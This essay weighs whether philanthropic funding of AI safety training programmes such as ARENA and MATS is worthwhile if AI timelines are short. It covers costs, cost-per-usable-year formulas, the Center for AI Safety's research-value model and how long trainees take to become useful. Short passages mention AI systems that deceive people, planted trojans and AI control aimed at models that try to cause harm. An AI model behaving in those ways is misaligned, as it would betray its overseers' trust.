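# Philanthropic spending on AI safety talent programmes when AI timelines are short

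## The programmes, their funders and the meaning of short timelines

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, either through misuse or by pursuing goals nobody intended. Some people in the field test what AI models can do, try to understand their internal workings, or design controls that hold even if a model works against its operators. Others write policy, advise governments or cover the industry as journalists.

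The field of AI safety is small and new. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that it had a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 and more than a thousand by 2025. Part of that growth came from talent programmes, meaning the courses, bootcamps, fellowships and mentorship schemes that bring people into AI safety work or make them better at it. These programmes are a form of field-building, which means enlarging or equipping a field rather than doing its research directly. Philanthropists fund much of this work, sometimes at tens of thousands of dollars per person. Some of them also think that AI able to do most research may arrive within a few years, which could leave people who train today little time to use their training. That raises the question of whether large spending on talent programmes would still be justified.

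### From a first course to a job

A newcomer often starts with a course. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit with a staff of seven, teaches AI safety online and has reached more than 7,000 people, according to 80,000 Hours. Someone who wants to do technical work may then attend a bootcamp, a full-time taught programme of one to several weeks, such as ARENA in London or one of ML4Good's shorter camps. The usual next step is a fellowship, which is about three months of paid, supervised research or policy work. MATS runs the largest fellowship, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs another called Astra. People then apply for jobs at research nonprofits, AI companies or public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and a few start their own organisations.

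Many people skip a step. MATS invites applications from technical researchers with no machine learning experience and from policy professionals with backgrounds in fields such as national security or nuclear policy.

ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is an example of a bootcamp. Its seventh round ran from January 5 to February 6, 2026, at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that houses several safety organisations. ARENA planned for around 30 participants and chose them in three steps, starting with a form that it asked applicants to finish within 90 minutes. Applicants needed some mathematics and coding. Participants received preparatory exercises a few weeks before the bootcamp.

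ARENA's first week covers the basics of neural networks and is optional for people who already know the material. Participants then build and train a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and study what happens inside it. Next they study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and then evaluations, for which each participant builds a multiple-choice test and runs it on current models. On most days they work through set coding exercises in pairs, with help from teaching assistants. They spend the last week on a small research project, which might replicate or extend a published paper. ARENA pays no stipend, but it covers travel, accommodation and meals.

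A MATS fellowship is longer and includes much less teaching. The Winter 2027 cohort runs for 12 weeks, from January 19 to April 10, mainly in Berkeley and London. Applicants choose among seven tracks, which include empirical research, theory, policy and governance, systems security and, since autumn 2026, biosecurity and founding new organisations. Each fellow works under a mentor, often a researcher at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or a nonprofit such as Redwood Research. The aim is original work, and many fellows co-author papers.

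After the 12 weeks, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS reports that over 80% of applicants receive one. MATS has also opened a residency for experienced researchers, who join as employees with health insurance, a retirement plan and what MATS describes as research computing with no preset cap. These later stages are closer to a research institute than to a school, so donors to MATS are paying for some research as well as training.

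### What a place costs

The best-known cost figure in the field is $40,800 for each additional MATS fellow. Ryan Kidd gave this figure on behalf of MATS while it was raising money for its 2026 programmes. It is a marginal cost for an organisation that already has its managers and offices, so the average cost per fellow is probably higher.

MATS has also become more generous since then. The table shows the stipend it has offered fellows and the compute, or processing power, for their experiments. The last column is calculated from these figures and excludes the additional costs of housing, meals, travel and staff.

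| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Compute budget | Stipend and compute together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 | $27,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month | about $30,000 |
| Winter 2027, non-technical | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | up to $8,000 a month | up to $43,200 |
| Winter 2027, technical | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | up to $16,000 a month | up to $67,200 |

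The terms that MATS announced for the summer fit within Kidd's figure of $40,800, leaving roughly $14,000 for housing, food, flights and supervision. The autumn terms, published a few months later, doubled the monthly compute budget but shortened the stay, so the total hardly changed. Under the winter terms, which MATS now offers, even a non-technical fellow who used the whole allowance would cost more than $40,800 before housing. A technical fellow who did so would cost about $81,000, if the other expenses have stayed near $14,000 and if Kidd's figure included compute.

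These are ceilings, and many fellows will spend less. MATS's programme page advertises $24,000 of compute, the lower of the two limits. Still, $40,800 is best read as a price for early 2026. A technical place will probably cost more in 2027, perhaps as much as double.

The cost per person of a bootcamp is harder to estimate. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, an entry on a site that collects grant records, lists a January 2025 grant to ARENA of £845,790, then about $1.04 million. The grant text doesn't give the number of cohorts. The grant would come to about $17,000 a person for two cohorts of 30, or about $11,500 for three, but other donors may have contributed, and part of the money may have gone to teaching materials that anyone can use.

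Companies pay more than either. Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and offers $3,850 a week in the United States plus roughly $15,000 a month in compute, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. That comes to about $125,000 per fellow before overheads. Anthropic bears this cost itself, but the figure gives an idea of what philanthropic programmes compete with when they recruit.

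### How many people, and whose money

According to 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation jointly estimate that all programmes together will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows for other kinds of work. Kairos itself runs a remote mentorship programme and supports university groups. Kidd planned for MATS to have 120 fellows in each of its summer and winter cohorts. If the autumn cohort were a similar size, MATS would train less than a fifth of the total.

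Two thousand research fellows is nearly twice the field's full-time workforce of the year before, which was just over a thousand. The estimate deserves some caution because it comes without a list of the programmes it covers, one person can do two fellowships in a year, and a part-time remote project is much smaller than three months in Berkeley. If each fellow cost $40,800, the year's total would be about $82 million, but the real sum could be higher or lower.

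Most of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It advises donors and makes grants across a dozen causes, from malaria to farm animal welfare. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, with about another $10 billion already in the foundation. It traces the couple's early interest in AI to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with the resources available. Other donors have begun to matter too. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, more than $200 million of it from funders other than Good Ventures.

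The AI share of that giving is growing fast. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects over $1 billion for 2026. Commitments in August 2026 alone were $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

Only part of this money pays for talent programmes. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, and Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. A closer figure is the more than $150 million that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building (field-building) team gave away in 2025. But besides talent programmes such as MATS and BlueDot Impact, that sum also covers careers advice, conferences, shared offices, journalism and student groups. The much larger totals for 2026 do not by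 themselves show that spending on talent programmes has grown in proportion.

Other funders are far smaller, though several are catching up. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, lists Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, at $60 million in 2025 and an expected $350 million in 2026. It lists the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, at nothing in 2025 and an expected $250 million in 2026. By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving will still spend more on AI safety in 2026 than all the other listed funders combined. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another.

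More funding may follow from the AI companies' own success. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has now listed its shares.

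### What "short timelines" means

In AI safety, "timelines" are estimates of when AI will reach some high level of ability. "Short timelines" here means the view that AI able to do the work of AI researchers will probably exist within about five years. The key quantity for a donor to talent programmes is a person's usable years, the time between when that person becomes useful and when AI makes their contribution too late or redundant. If such AI arrives at the end of 2029, a fellow who finishes in April 2027 has at most two years and eight months, and less if it takes a while to find a job and learn it. If it arrives in 2050, the same fellow has most of a career.

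Serious forecasts cover that whole range. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is near the early end. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, though the group's own central estimates have been somewhat later. In large surveys, AI researchers have given even odds of human-level AI only by around the middle of the century. Their answers shift a good deal with the wording of the question, and they concern a more demanding event, in which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI could take over most AI research well before it met that standard, so part of the gap between the two groups, though probably not all of it, exists because they are forecasting different events.

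Coefficient Giving now expects transformative AI sooner than it once did. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, in a passage quoted in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). Ten years later, the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking writes that many experts now think such AI could come within the next few years. Her own timelines have shortened because of faster progress, AI systems that write software, and the leading companies' revenue growth. One Coefficient Giving team plans for transformative AI arriving within the next few years. Its other AI teams hedge across different timelines, and she considers most of the work worth doing even if transformative AI takes much longer.

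People who accept short timelines disagree about what those timelines imply for training. Defenders of the programmes say that many entrants do useful work within a year, and that the field lacks skilled people more than money. Some also argue that spending too little now would be a worse mistake than spending too much, since organisations need time to grow before any new wave of donations reaches them. Sceptics say that many people who start today will never catch up with AI systems at research, and that the money would do more good if it went to people who already know the work. A middle position is to cut back on the earliest stages, such as outreach to school pupils, and keep funding people who are months away from a job. Other critics object to the programmes whatever the timelines, because they think the programmes supply staff to the companies racing to build powerful AI, or spend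 lavishly with too little scrutiny.

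## The cost-benefit calculation and how it depends on timelines

The case for paying for talent programmes has four premises:

1. More skilled people working on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe.
2. The programmes produce people who would not otherwise have come into the field.
3. Those people become useful before AI makes their contribution too late or redundant.
4. The donor has no better use for the money.

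All of these conditions have to hold, at least in part. A very well taught bootcamp achieves little if its graduates would have taken the same jobs anyway. Recruiting someone who would otherwise have gone into banking also achieves little if AI takes over safety research before she has learned the work.

Estimates can easily overstate how much one more person lowers the risk. The essay *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* starts from a 10% chance that researchers avert a disaster in the cases where their work could matter, and divides it by the expected number of people in the field. A commenter objected that this gives a researcher's average effect, but the decision to add one depends on the marginal effect. A field of 500 people probably has much more than half as much chance of averting a disaster as a field of 1,000. The commenter proposed assuming instead that each doubling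 of total effort cuts the risk by a similar amount.

Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of effort, measured by headcount, lowers the risk by one percentage point. Growth from 30 people to 1,000 is about five doublings, so each person has lowered the risk by roughly 1 in 20,000 on average. The next person to join lowers it by only about 1 in 70,000, and by 1 in 140,000 once the field has 2,000 people, so an additional researcher is worth less as the programmes produce more of them. A donor might still consider the smallest of these reductions a bargain, because 1 in 140,000 is worth about 57,000 lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive.

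### The multiplier argument

In 2026 Asya Bergal, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, set out what people in the field call the multiplier argument. If you spend a little time getting an equally talented friend to do safety work for the rest of their life, instead of spending that time on safety work yourself, you almost double what you achieve over your career, because recruiting them takes so little of your time.

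Bergal calls this the naive version of the case and says it depends on how good your own work would have been and how easily you can persuade people as able as you. It also depends on how much work those people can do "for the rest of their life", which is less if timelines are short.

Suppose an attempt to recruit someone takes three months, succeeds one time in five, and produces a person who needs six months to become useful. If AI able to do the work arrives in 15 years, the attempt yields about 35 months of work on average, far more than the three months spent recruiting. The yield falls to about 11 months if AI arrives in five years, and to 3.6 months if it arrives in two, which is only slightly more than the recruiter could have done alone in the same three months. If only one attempt in 20 succeeds, recruiting is still worthwhile on the 15-year timeline, where it yields nearly nine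 months of work, but on the two-year timeline it yields less than one month.

So the multiplier can survive short timelines, but only when recruiting is quick and often works.

### The cost of an additional year

The same reasoning gives a donor a simple formula:

**cost per additional usable year = price per participant ÷ (share who are additional × usable years)**

The share who are additional is the fraction of participants who work in AI safety but would not have done so without the programme. It is smaller than the fraction who end up in the field. Kidd reports that 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety, but that figure includes people who would have done so anyway. The usable years are the years until AI arrives minus the lag, which is the time between the donor's payment and the first useful work.

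MATS costs $40,800 per participant. If, for illustration, 20% of participants are additional, each additional person costs the donor $204,000. With an assumed lag of six months, that person has 1.5 usable years if AI arrives in two years, so each usable year costs $136,000. A usable year costs $45,333 if AI arrives in five years and $14,069 if it arrives in 15.

Nobody knows which of these timelines will happen, so a donor has to weight them by probability. With a 30% chance of two years, a 40% chance of five and a 30% chance of 15, the expected number of usable years is 0.45 + 1.8 + 4.35, or 6.6, so spending $204,000 works out to about $30,900 per usable year. Taking the weighted average of the three prices instead, which gives about $63,000, would be a mistake because the donor spends the same amount in every case and only the number of usable years varies.

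This donor thinks AI will probably arrive within five years, but about two thirds of the 6.6 expected years come from the 15-year case, which has only a 30% probability. Someone who cites $30,900 per usable year as evidence that training is worthwhile on short timelines is therefore relying mostly on the possibility that timelines are long. A donor who ruled out the 15-year case and kept the relative probabilities of the other two would expect about 3.2 usable years at roughly $63,500 each.

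The share of people who are additional matters just as much. If it is 5% instead of 20%, every cost quadruples. The table shows both cases, and the result of adding a salary of $150,000 a year, another illustrative figure.

| AI arrives in | Usable years | Cost per year, 20% additional | Cost per year, 5% additional | With salary, 20% additional | With salary, 5% additional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
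| 2 years | 1.5 | $136,000 | $544,000 | $286,000 | $694,000 |
| 5 years | 4.5 | $45,333 | $181,333 | $195,333 | $331,333 |
| 15 years | 14.5 | $14,069 | $56,276 | $164,069 | $206,276 |
| Mixed forecast | 6.6 | about $30,900 | about $123,600 | about $180,900 | about $273,600 |

The salary belongs in the calculation because a trained person produces nothing unless someone employs them. Including it also makes timelines matter less. Assuming 20% additionality and leaving out salaries, a usable year costs nearly ten times as much if AI arrives in two years as in 15. With salaries included, it costs less than twice as much, because most of the money goes on employing people, which costs the same each year whatever the timeline.

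The cost to the donor depends on who pays the salary. If a government institute or an AI company pays it, the donor pays only for the training. If the same few philanthropists pay for both, a year of work from a newly trained person costs them $286,000 on the two-year timeline, compared with $150,000 for someone who can already do the job. Training would then be a poor deal, unless nobody suitable is looking for work.

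The lag matters much more on a short timeline than on a long one. A one-year lag raises the cost of a usable year from $136,000 to $204,000 on the two-year timeline, but by only about $500 on the 15-year timeline. If the lag is two years, a donor who expects AI in two years gets no usable years at all.

A more expensive programme raises every figure in proportion. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* provides a stipend of $8,400 a month and about $15,000 a month of compute for each empirical researcher, so three months would cost about $70,000 per researcher before staff and office space. If 20% of those fellows were additional, a usable year on the two-year timeline would cost about $234,000, again before salary.

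A donor can also use the formula to find the minimum share of participants who must be additional. Suppose she would pay up to $100,000, on top of salary, for an additional year of safety work. If AI arrives in two years, the programme, at $40,800 a place, meets her standard if at least 27% of participants are additional. The threshold falls to 9% if AI arrives in five years and to under 3% if it arrives in 15. A donor who expects AI very soon therefore needs much stronger evidence that a programme changes careers than one who expects it much later.

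### The Center for AI Safety's model

The formula treats every year of work as equal. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, tried to do better in July 2023 with a pair of models, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. Both measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, who is at peak productivity, works in the present, stays in the AI profession, and studies something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. (Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to withstand inputs designed to fool it.)

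CAIS adjusts everyone else up or down from that standard. It counts a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one. It rates work on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model, as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and it rates some other research as worth nothing for safety. For each participant it then calculates:

**QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt**

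The integral adds up the value of a person's research over the 60 years after the programme begins. CAIS calculates the total with and without the programme, and the difference is the benefit. Dividing this benefit by the cost gives QARYs per $1 million.

The simplest example in the professional model is a programme that spends $100,000 on 100 researchers and gives each a 1% chance of moving from irrelevant work to adversarial robustness. Over 60 years, with no discounting, each participant adds 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs, so the programme adds 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million. The programme would yield 50 QARYs per $1 million if human research stopped mattering after five years, and 20 if it stopped mattering after two.

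Students fare worse because they start research later. In the corresponding example from the student model, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, who graduate after two years and each have a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Over 60 years, this produces 58 QARYs per $1 million. The figure falls to 3 if AI takes over the research in five years, and to zero if it does so in two.

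CAIS's estimates for real and hypothetical programmes include all the adjustments:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at the NeurIPS conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a research prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
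| *Baseline: one scientist for a year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| *Baseline: one PhD student for five years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for school pupils | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The baselines represent the alternative of paying someone to research trojans. CAIS assumes a scientist with ten times the average ability, working on a topic with ten times the standard relevance. One year of that work is worth about 100 QARYs, or 84 after small deductions for time and productivity. The PhD student gets the same tenfold multipliers but counts as a tenth of a scientist, works at about half of peak productivity, and does much of the work in later years.

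The figure for the social event is so large mainly because the event, held at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, cost only about $15 a head. CAIS assumed that meeting safety researchers there would shift guests' later research very slightly towards safety for many years. That works out at more than 0.4 QARYs per guest, which seems high for an evening reception, especially since CAIS counted anyone who stayed longer than about five minutes.

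The programmes that teach people did far worse. The summer course and the Atlas Fellowship fell below both baselines, so by CAIS's own estimates a donor would have done better to pay a scientist. The student group came close to the scientist baseline, and the undergraduate stipends beat it. CAIS had since replaced the summer course with one it expected to be more cost-effective, and the Atlas Fellowship had aims besides technical safety research, which the model does not count. Neither model covers a bootcamp like ARENA or a fellowship like MATS, so neither shows whether those are worth the money.

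CAIS warned readers against relying too heavily on these estimates. It called its assumptions "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone" and said that most came second-hand, after a short moment of thought. The most important guess is how far a programme shifts people towards relevant research. Plausible disagreements about relevance alone could change a result a thousandfold. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, CAIS assumed that average relevance among scientists, professors and PhD students would rise from 5.05 to 5.15. It got such numbers by asking practitioners what they believed, and it recommended that future assessments compare participants' research records with those of a control group.

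Both models discount the value of research by 20% for each year of delay, rather than including a date on which AI takes over research. CAIS applies this discount mainly because early work can shape a young subfield. It also considers a 30% rate plausible and notes that shorter timelines would raise the rate. Together with the adjustments for productivity and for people leaving AI, the discount cuts the estimates about 14-fold for the professional events, 20-fold for the student group, 50-fold for the summer course and 70-fold for Atlas, whose participants were the youngest.

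A constant annual discount still reduces the value of late research less than a deadline does. At a 20% discount rate, research that a student begins in eight years keeps about 17% of its value, but it is worth nothing if AI takes over in five years. CAIS found that the student group, which includes PhD students, ranks first among the student programmes at very high discount rates, because older students produce research sooner.

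Estimates that assume a fixed career length are more sensitive to timelines. One rough calculation for AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme, used a cost of $30,000 per new researcher and assumed each would do ten quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). That gives 333 QARYs per $1 million, close to the figure for the Trojan Detection Challenge. If only two of the ten years are usable, the figure falls to 67.

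Even 67 is an overestimate, because it assumes that every new recruit becomes a full research scientist and that later years count as much as the present one. At a 20% annual discount, ten years of research are worth about 4.5 years of present work. If, in addition, only half of the recruits become scientists and the rest count for nothing, the ten-year figure drops from 333 to about 75 and the two-year figure from 67 to about 30. Shortening the career from ten years to two then reduces the programme's value by 60%, compared with 80% before discounting, because the discount already makes much of the later work worth less.

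### What the calculations leave out

People vary widely in how much they achieve, which a single average doesn't capture. Kidd reports that 10% of MATS's pre-2025 alumni founded AI safety organisations or teams. If one in ten of the additional people is a founder, and a founder's year is worth 20 ordinary ones, then the average additional year is worth 2.9 ordinary years and the cost of an ordinary year's worth of work falls by about two thirds. But founders may be the people most likely to have entered the field without the programme, in which case it deserves less credit for them.

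One disadvantage of the QARY compared with the simple formula is that it counts only research, so a programme that trained excellent advisers to legislators would score zero. Neither method subtracts anything for graduates who go into capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer.

The formula also counts each participant as either additional or not, although a programme may simply bring someone into the field sooner. If half of the participants would have joined a year later without it, the programme gains an average of half a year of work per participant, whether AI arrives in two years or 15. On the two-year timeline, participants who would never have joined otherwise add only 0.3 years per participant. Including both gains lowers the cost of a year of work from $136,000 to $51,000. Short timelines therefore reduce the benefit of bringing people in sooner by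 less than they reduce the benefit of recruiting people who would never have joined, as long as the extra work happens before AI arrives.

The formula ignores any research done during the fellowship, because it falls within the lag. Kidd counts more than 120 papers from 446 MATS alumni. If a fellow spends 12 weeks working half as productively as an established researcher, and would otherwise have done no safety research in that time, the fellowship directly yields about 0.115 years of work. That would reduce the cost of a year of work on the two-year timeline from $136,000 to about $98,000. On the 15-year timeline, it would save only about $500. A bootcamp built around set exercises gets much less of this benefit.

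The calculation also depends on whether a year of work just before advanced AI arrives is worth more or less than a year of work now. CAIS's discount implies that the later year is worth less, because early researchers open up subjects that others then join. Work also needs time to reach the engineers or officials who could use it. The opposing view is that the most valuable safety research requires more advanced models, which only later researchers will have. Some of the most consequential decisions about AI may also come late.

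Applying CAIS's 20% discount to the mixed forecast raises the cost per year of work from about $30,900 to about $81,000, with future work converted to its equivalent in present-day work. It also cuts the 15-year case's share of the benefit from two thirds to a little under half. A donor might go further and give extra weight to work done if AI comes soon, perhaps because fewer people will have had time to prepare. In the undiscounted example, a year of work in the two-year case would have to be worth nearly ten times as much as a year in the 15-year case for the two cases to contribute equally.

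## How soon a trained person does useful work

The six-month lag used in most of the examples above is realistic for some people but much too short for others. Training takes up only a small part of the lag. A programme first has to find and choose its participants, and after it ends they may attend another programme before they find a job and learn to do it well.

### From application to job

The first stages, from application to the end of teaching, took about four months in the eighth round of the ARENA bootcamp. ARENA opened applications on February 24, 2026, ran a coding test from mid-March, held interviews in early April and announced its decisions on April 15. The bootcamp lasted from May 25 to June 26. Selection took seven weeks, successful applicants waited about six more, and the teaching took five. Donors pay even earlier, and if one grant funds a year of cohorts, the last may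 start many months after the payment.

Participants estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average. At that pace, someone who began studying on the day applications opened would have finished in early May, three weeks before the bootcamp started. But many people would never finish ten weeks of studying alone. One participant told ARENA that the main benefit, more than the speed, was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all.

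Most participants in the ARENA bootcamp still had to find a job when it ended. Six of the 26 had full-time AI safety positions starting within four months, but all six had secured them before the bootcamp began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which resulted directly from being at ARENA. Eight more were applying for jobs, five planned to apply later, and one was aiming for work that combines AI safety and biosecurity. ARENA collected these answers on the last day, so they don't show how long the other 20 took to find work.

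Eight of the 26 participants came from AI safety work or fellowships. ARENA includes independent researchers and people who had recently finished another programme in this group. Attending a second programme adds cost as well as time. At the prices given earlier, donors spend roughly $52,000 to $58,000 on someone who attends ARENA and then MATS before that person produces any work in a job.

An average number of programmes per hire would be useful, but the public evidence is mostly individual histories. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) collected several from people whose work she considers high-impact, six of which are in the table.

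| Person | Steps along the way | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | Grant for part-time research, MATS | Founder of Apollo Research |
| Max Nadeau | Retreat, teaching at a bootcamp, internship | Grantmaker at Coefficient Giving |
| Adam Kaufman | University reading group, retreat, MATS | Researcher at Redwood Research |
| Gabriel Wu | University discussion group, workshop, bootcamp, internship | Alignment researcher at OpenAI |
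| Catherine Brewer | University group, two fellowships | Grantmaker at Coefficient Giving |
| Ryan Kidd | University group, online course, workshop, MATS | Co-leader of MATS |

All six took more than one step, although some steps were short and several people took them while studying for a degree. The gaps between programmes can also be long. Someone who finished ARENA in June 2026 and joined MATS's Winter 2027 cohort would wait about 30 weeks. The next table shows the total length of the path with and without that fellowship, including an assumed three months to find a job and three more to become productive.

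| Stage | Bootcamp, then job | Bootcamp, fellowship, then job |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for the bootcamp | 7 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Wait for the bootcamp | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Bootcamp | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Wait for the fellowship | none | 30 weeks |
| Fellowship | none | 12 weeks |
| Finding a job (assumed) | 13 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Becoming productive (assumed) | 13 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Total | 44 weeks | 86 weeks |

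If we count from when ARENA's applications open, the first person starts doing useful work at the end of December 2026 and the second in October 2027. If AI that can do their work arrives at the end of 2028, the first has two years of useful work and the second has a little over 14 months. If it arrives at the end of 2027, the first has a year and the second has about ten weeks.

The fellowship may still be worth the delay, because it should make people better researchers and they may produce something useful during it. Ignoring any work done during the fellowship, a person who takes it would need to be about 1.7 times as productive as one who doesn't to achieve as much by the end of 2028. If AI arrived at the end of 2036 instead, being 9% more productive would be enough. Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for hiring people straight after a bootcamp when they are good enough, and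 for shortening the wait between programmes, which is far longer than the teaching.

### How often it takes less than a year

In the discussion of Bergal's essay, someone asked whether short timelines favoured direct work over capacity-building. According to one reply, most capacity-building still looks very good even on very short timelines, because the time between getting engaged and doing useful work is "really short in many cases", often under a year, even for some university students. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, made a similar point to Bergal. He thinks that each year the field is somewhat better off because of capacity-building done that year or the year before.

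Some of the histories support this. Nadeau had three weeks to learn the material before he taught at a Redwood bootcamp. He expected to be in the San Francisco Bay Area for three days, stayed for six weeks and then became an intern there. Hobbhahn took part in MATS in early 2023, decided that AI systems that deceive people were the biggest problem, saw that nobody was testing for this, and started Apollo Research to do it.

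But the length of Hobbhahn's lag depends on where you start counting. He went from MATS to founding Apollo in months, but he had begun part-time safety research with a grant the year before, and counting from then gives about a year. Counting from 2015, when he first came across the subject through Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week of university, gives about eight years. In that time he took degrees in cognitive science and computer science and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. MATS may well have turned a prepared researcher into a founder quickly, but this doesn't mean it could do the same for a beginner.

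These cases are also a biased sample, because Bergal asked only people who she thinks are doing high-impact work how they came to do it. That excludes anyone who finished two fellowships and is still looking for a job, or who gave up and went back to software engineering. Suppose that 100 people enter the field, 15 do useful work within a year, 35 take three years and 50 never do any. The 15 quick successes would be enough to justify the phrase "many cases", even though most entrants would take three years or never do useful work.

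A programme would have to follow everyone it admitted, including dropouts, to measure the lag properly, and record when each person first did work that an employer or another researcher found useful. ARENA's last-day survey would be a good starting point if someone surveyed the same 26 people again after six and twelve months. University groups would need a longer follow-up, since most of their effect probably comes several years after a student first attends.

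So far, there is good evidence that the lag before a trained person does useful work can be under a year, but not that it typically is. A lag that short is most plausible for people who arrive with most of the skills they need, who are also the people most likely to have entered the field without a programme's help.

### Whether AI gets there first

A short lag helps little if AI systems improve faster than the newcomer. In the same discussion, one commenter guessed that perhaps half of the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year will "forever lag behind frontier AI systems in AI research ability". This commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts at practically all intellectual work in 2028, and would already give lower priority to the early stages of recruitment.

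A made-up scale of research ability shows how this could happen. Suppose AI systems are at 30 and gain two points a month, and a newcomer starts at 20 and gains three. She catches up after ten months, while a slower learner who gains one and a half points a month never does. If the first newcomer starts six months later, when AI has reached 42, she needs 22 months to catch up. A delay in starting can therefore postpone catching up by much longer than the delay itself, in this case by 18 months. If AI speeds up to three points a month while she is still behind, she will never catch up.

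It is hard to say how fast AI is progressing, but forecasts have shortened. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15% before, though its author describes these guesses as unstable. Many employees of the leading AI companies are more confident and expect full automation within a year or two, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an essay about hiring at Coefficient Giving. These employees see the newest systems first, but this is an expectation rather than a measurement, and these companies may attract people who already believe progress will be fast.

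By Redwood's figure, there is a more than 70% chance that people will still play a part in AI research at the end of 2028. Someone who applied to a bootcamp in October 2026 and took 44 weeks to become useful would have nearly 17 months of work before that date, and someone who took 86 weeks would have about seven. This forecast gives donors a reason to prefer quicker routes, but not to stop funding training.

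AI will probably take over some parts of research well before it can do all of them. Redwood Research expects that by the end of 2026 AI systems will succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the results are easy and cheap to check and the task needs few new ideas. Bootcamp exercises are much smaller, and most are easy to check, so the skills a newcomer learns first may be the first to lose their value. The skills of choosing a good question and noticing that an impressive result is wrong should stay valuable for longer, but most people also take longer to learn them.

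Programmes can respond by changing what they teach. ARENA acknowledges that current techniques can become obsolete within months. For its eighth round it added material on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they try to cause harm, and a new chapter on alignment science. Participants' most common requests for further material included how to work with AI agents that write code, and scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or plentiful for people to check directly. People with these skills might become more useful as AI improves, at least for a while.

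The commenter's estimate is about research ability, and a person who is worse than AI at research may still be useful. If computing power is scarce, people can do tasks that nobody has spare AI capacity for. People may also have to check the work of AI systems they don't yet trust, which requires understanding that work. A follow-up comment accepted that newcomers don't need five years of experience, but predicted that anyone managing AI agents without a minimum of background knowledge would soon find that another AI agent could do their job.

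### What newcomers can do besides research

One person replied to the commenter that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research. On this view, most of it comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI, how much is at stake and what might reduce the risk, and some comes from building tools or using AI systems in ways that help governments and companies coordinate. This person also thinks most current alignment research is useless, but said the argument didn't depend on that.

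The response conceded that the worry about being overtaken by AI applies much less to policy and communications. A legislator who trusts an adviser will still do so when a better language model comes out, and people may want to hear about the dangers of AI from another person. Operations staff and managers, who are already in short supply in the field, are in a similar position as long as organisations consist largely of people. All of these roles could be automated, but people can do them well even if AI is better than they are at research.

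One reply is that newcomers who can't contribute to research get fewer opportunities, because mentors and collaborators gain nothing from working with them. I find this convincing for technical fellowships, which mainly offer close work with a mentor, but less so for a policy fellowship or a journalism course.

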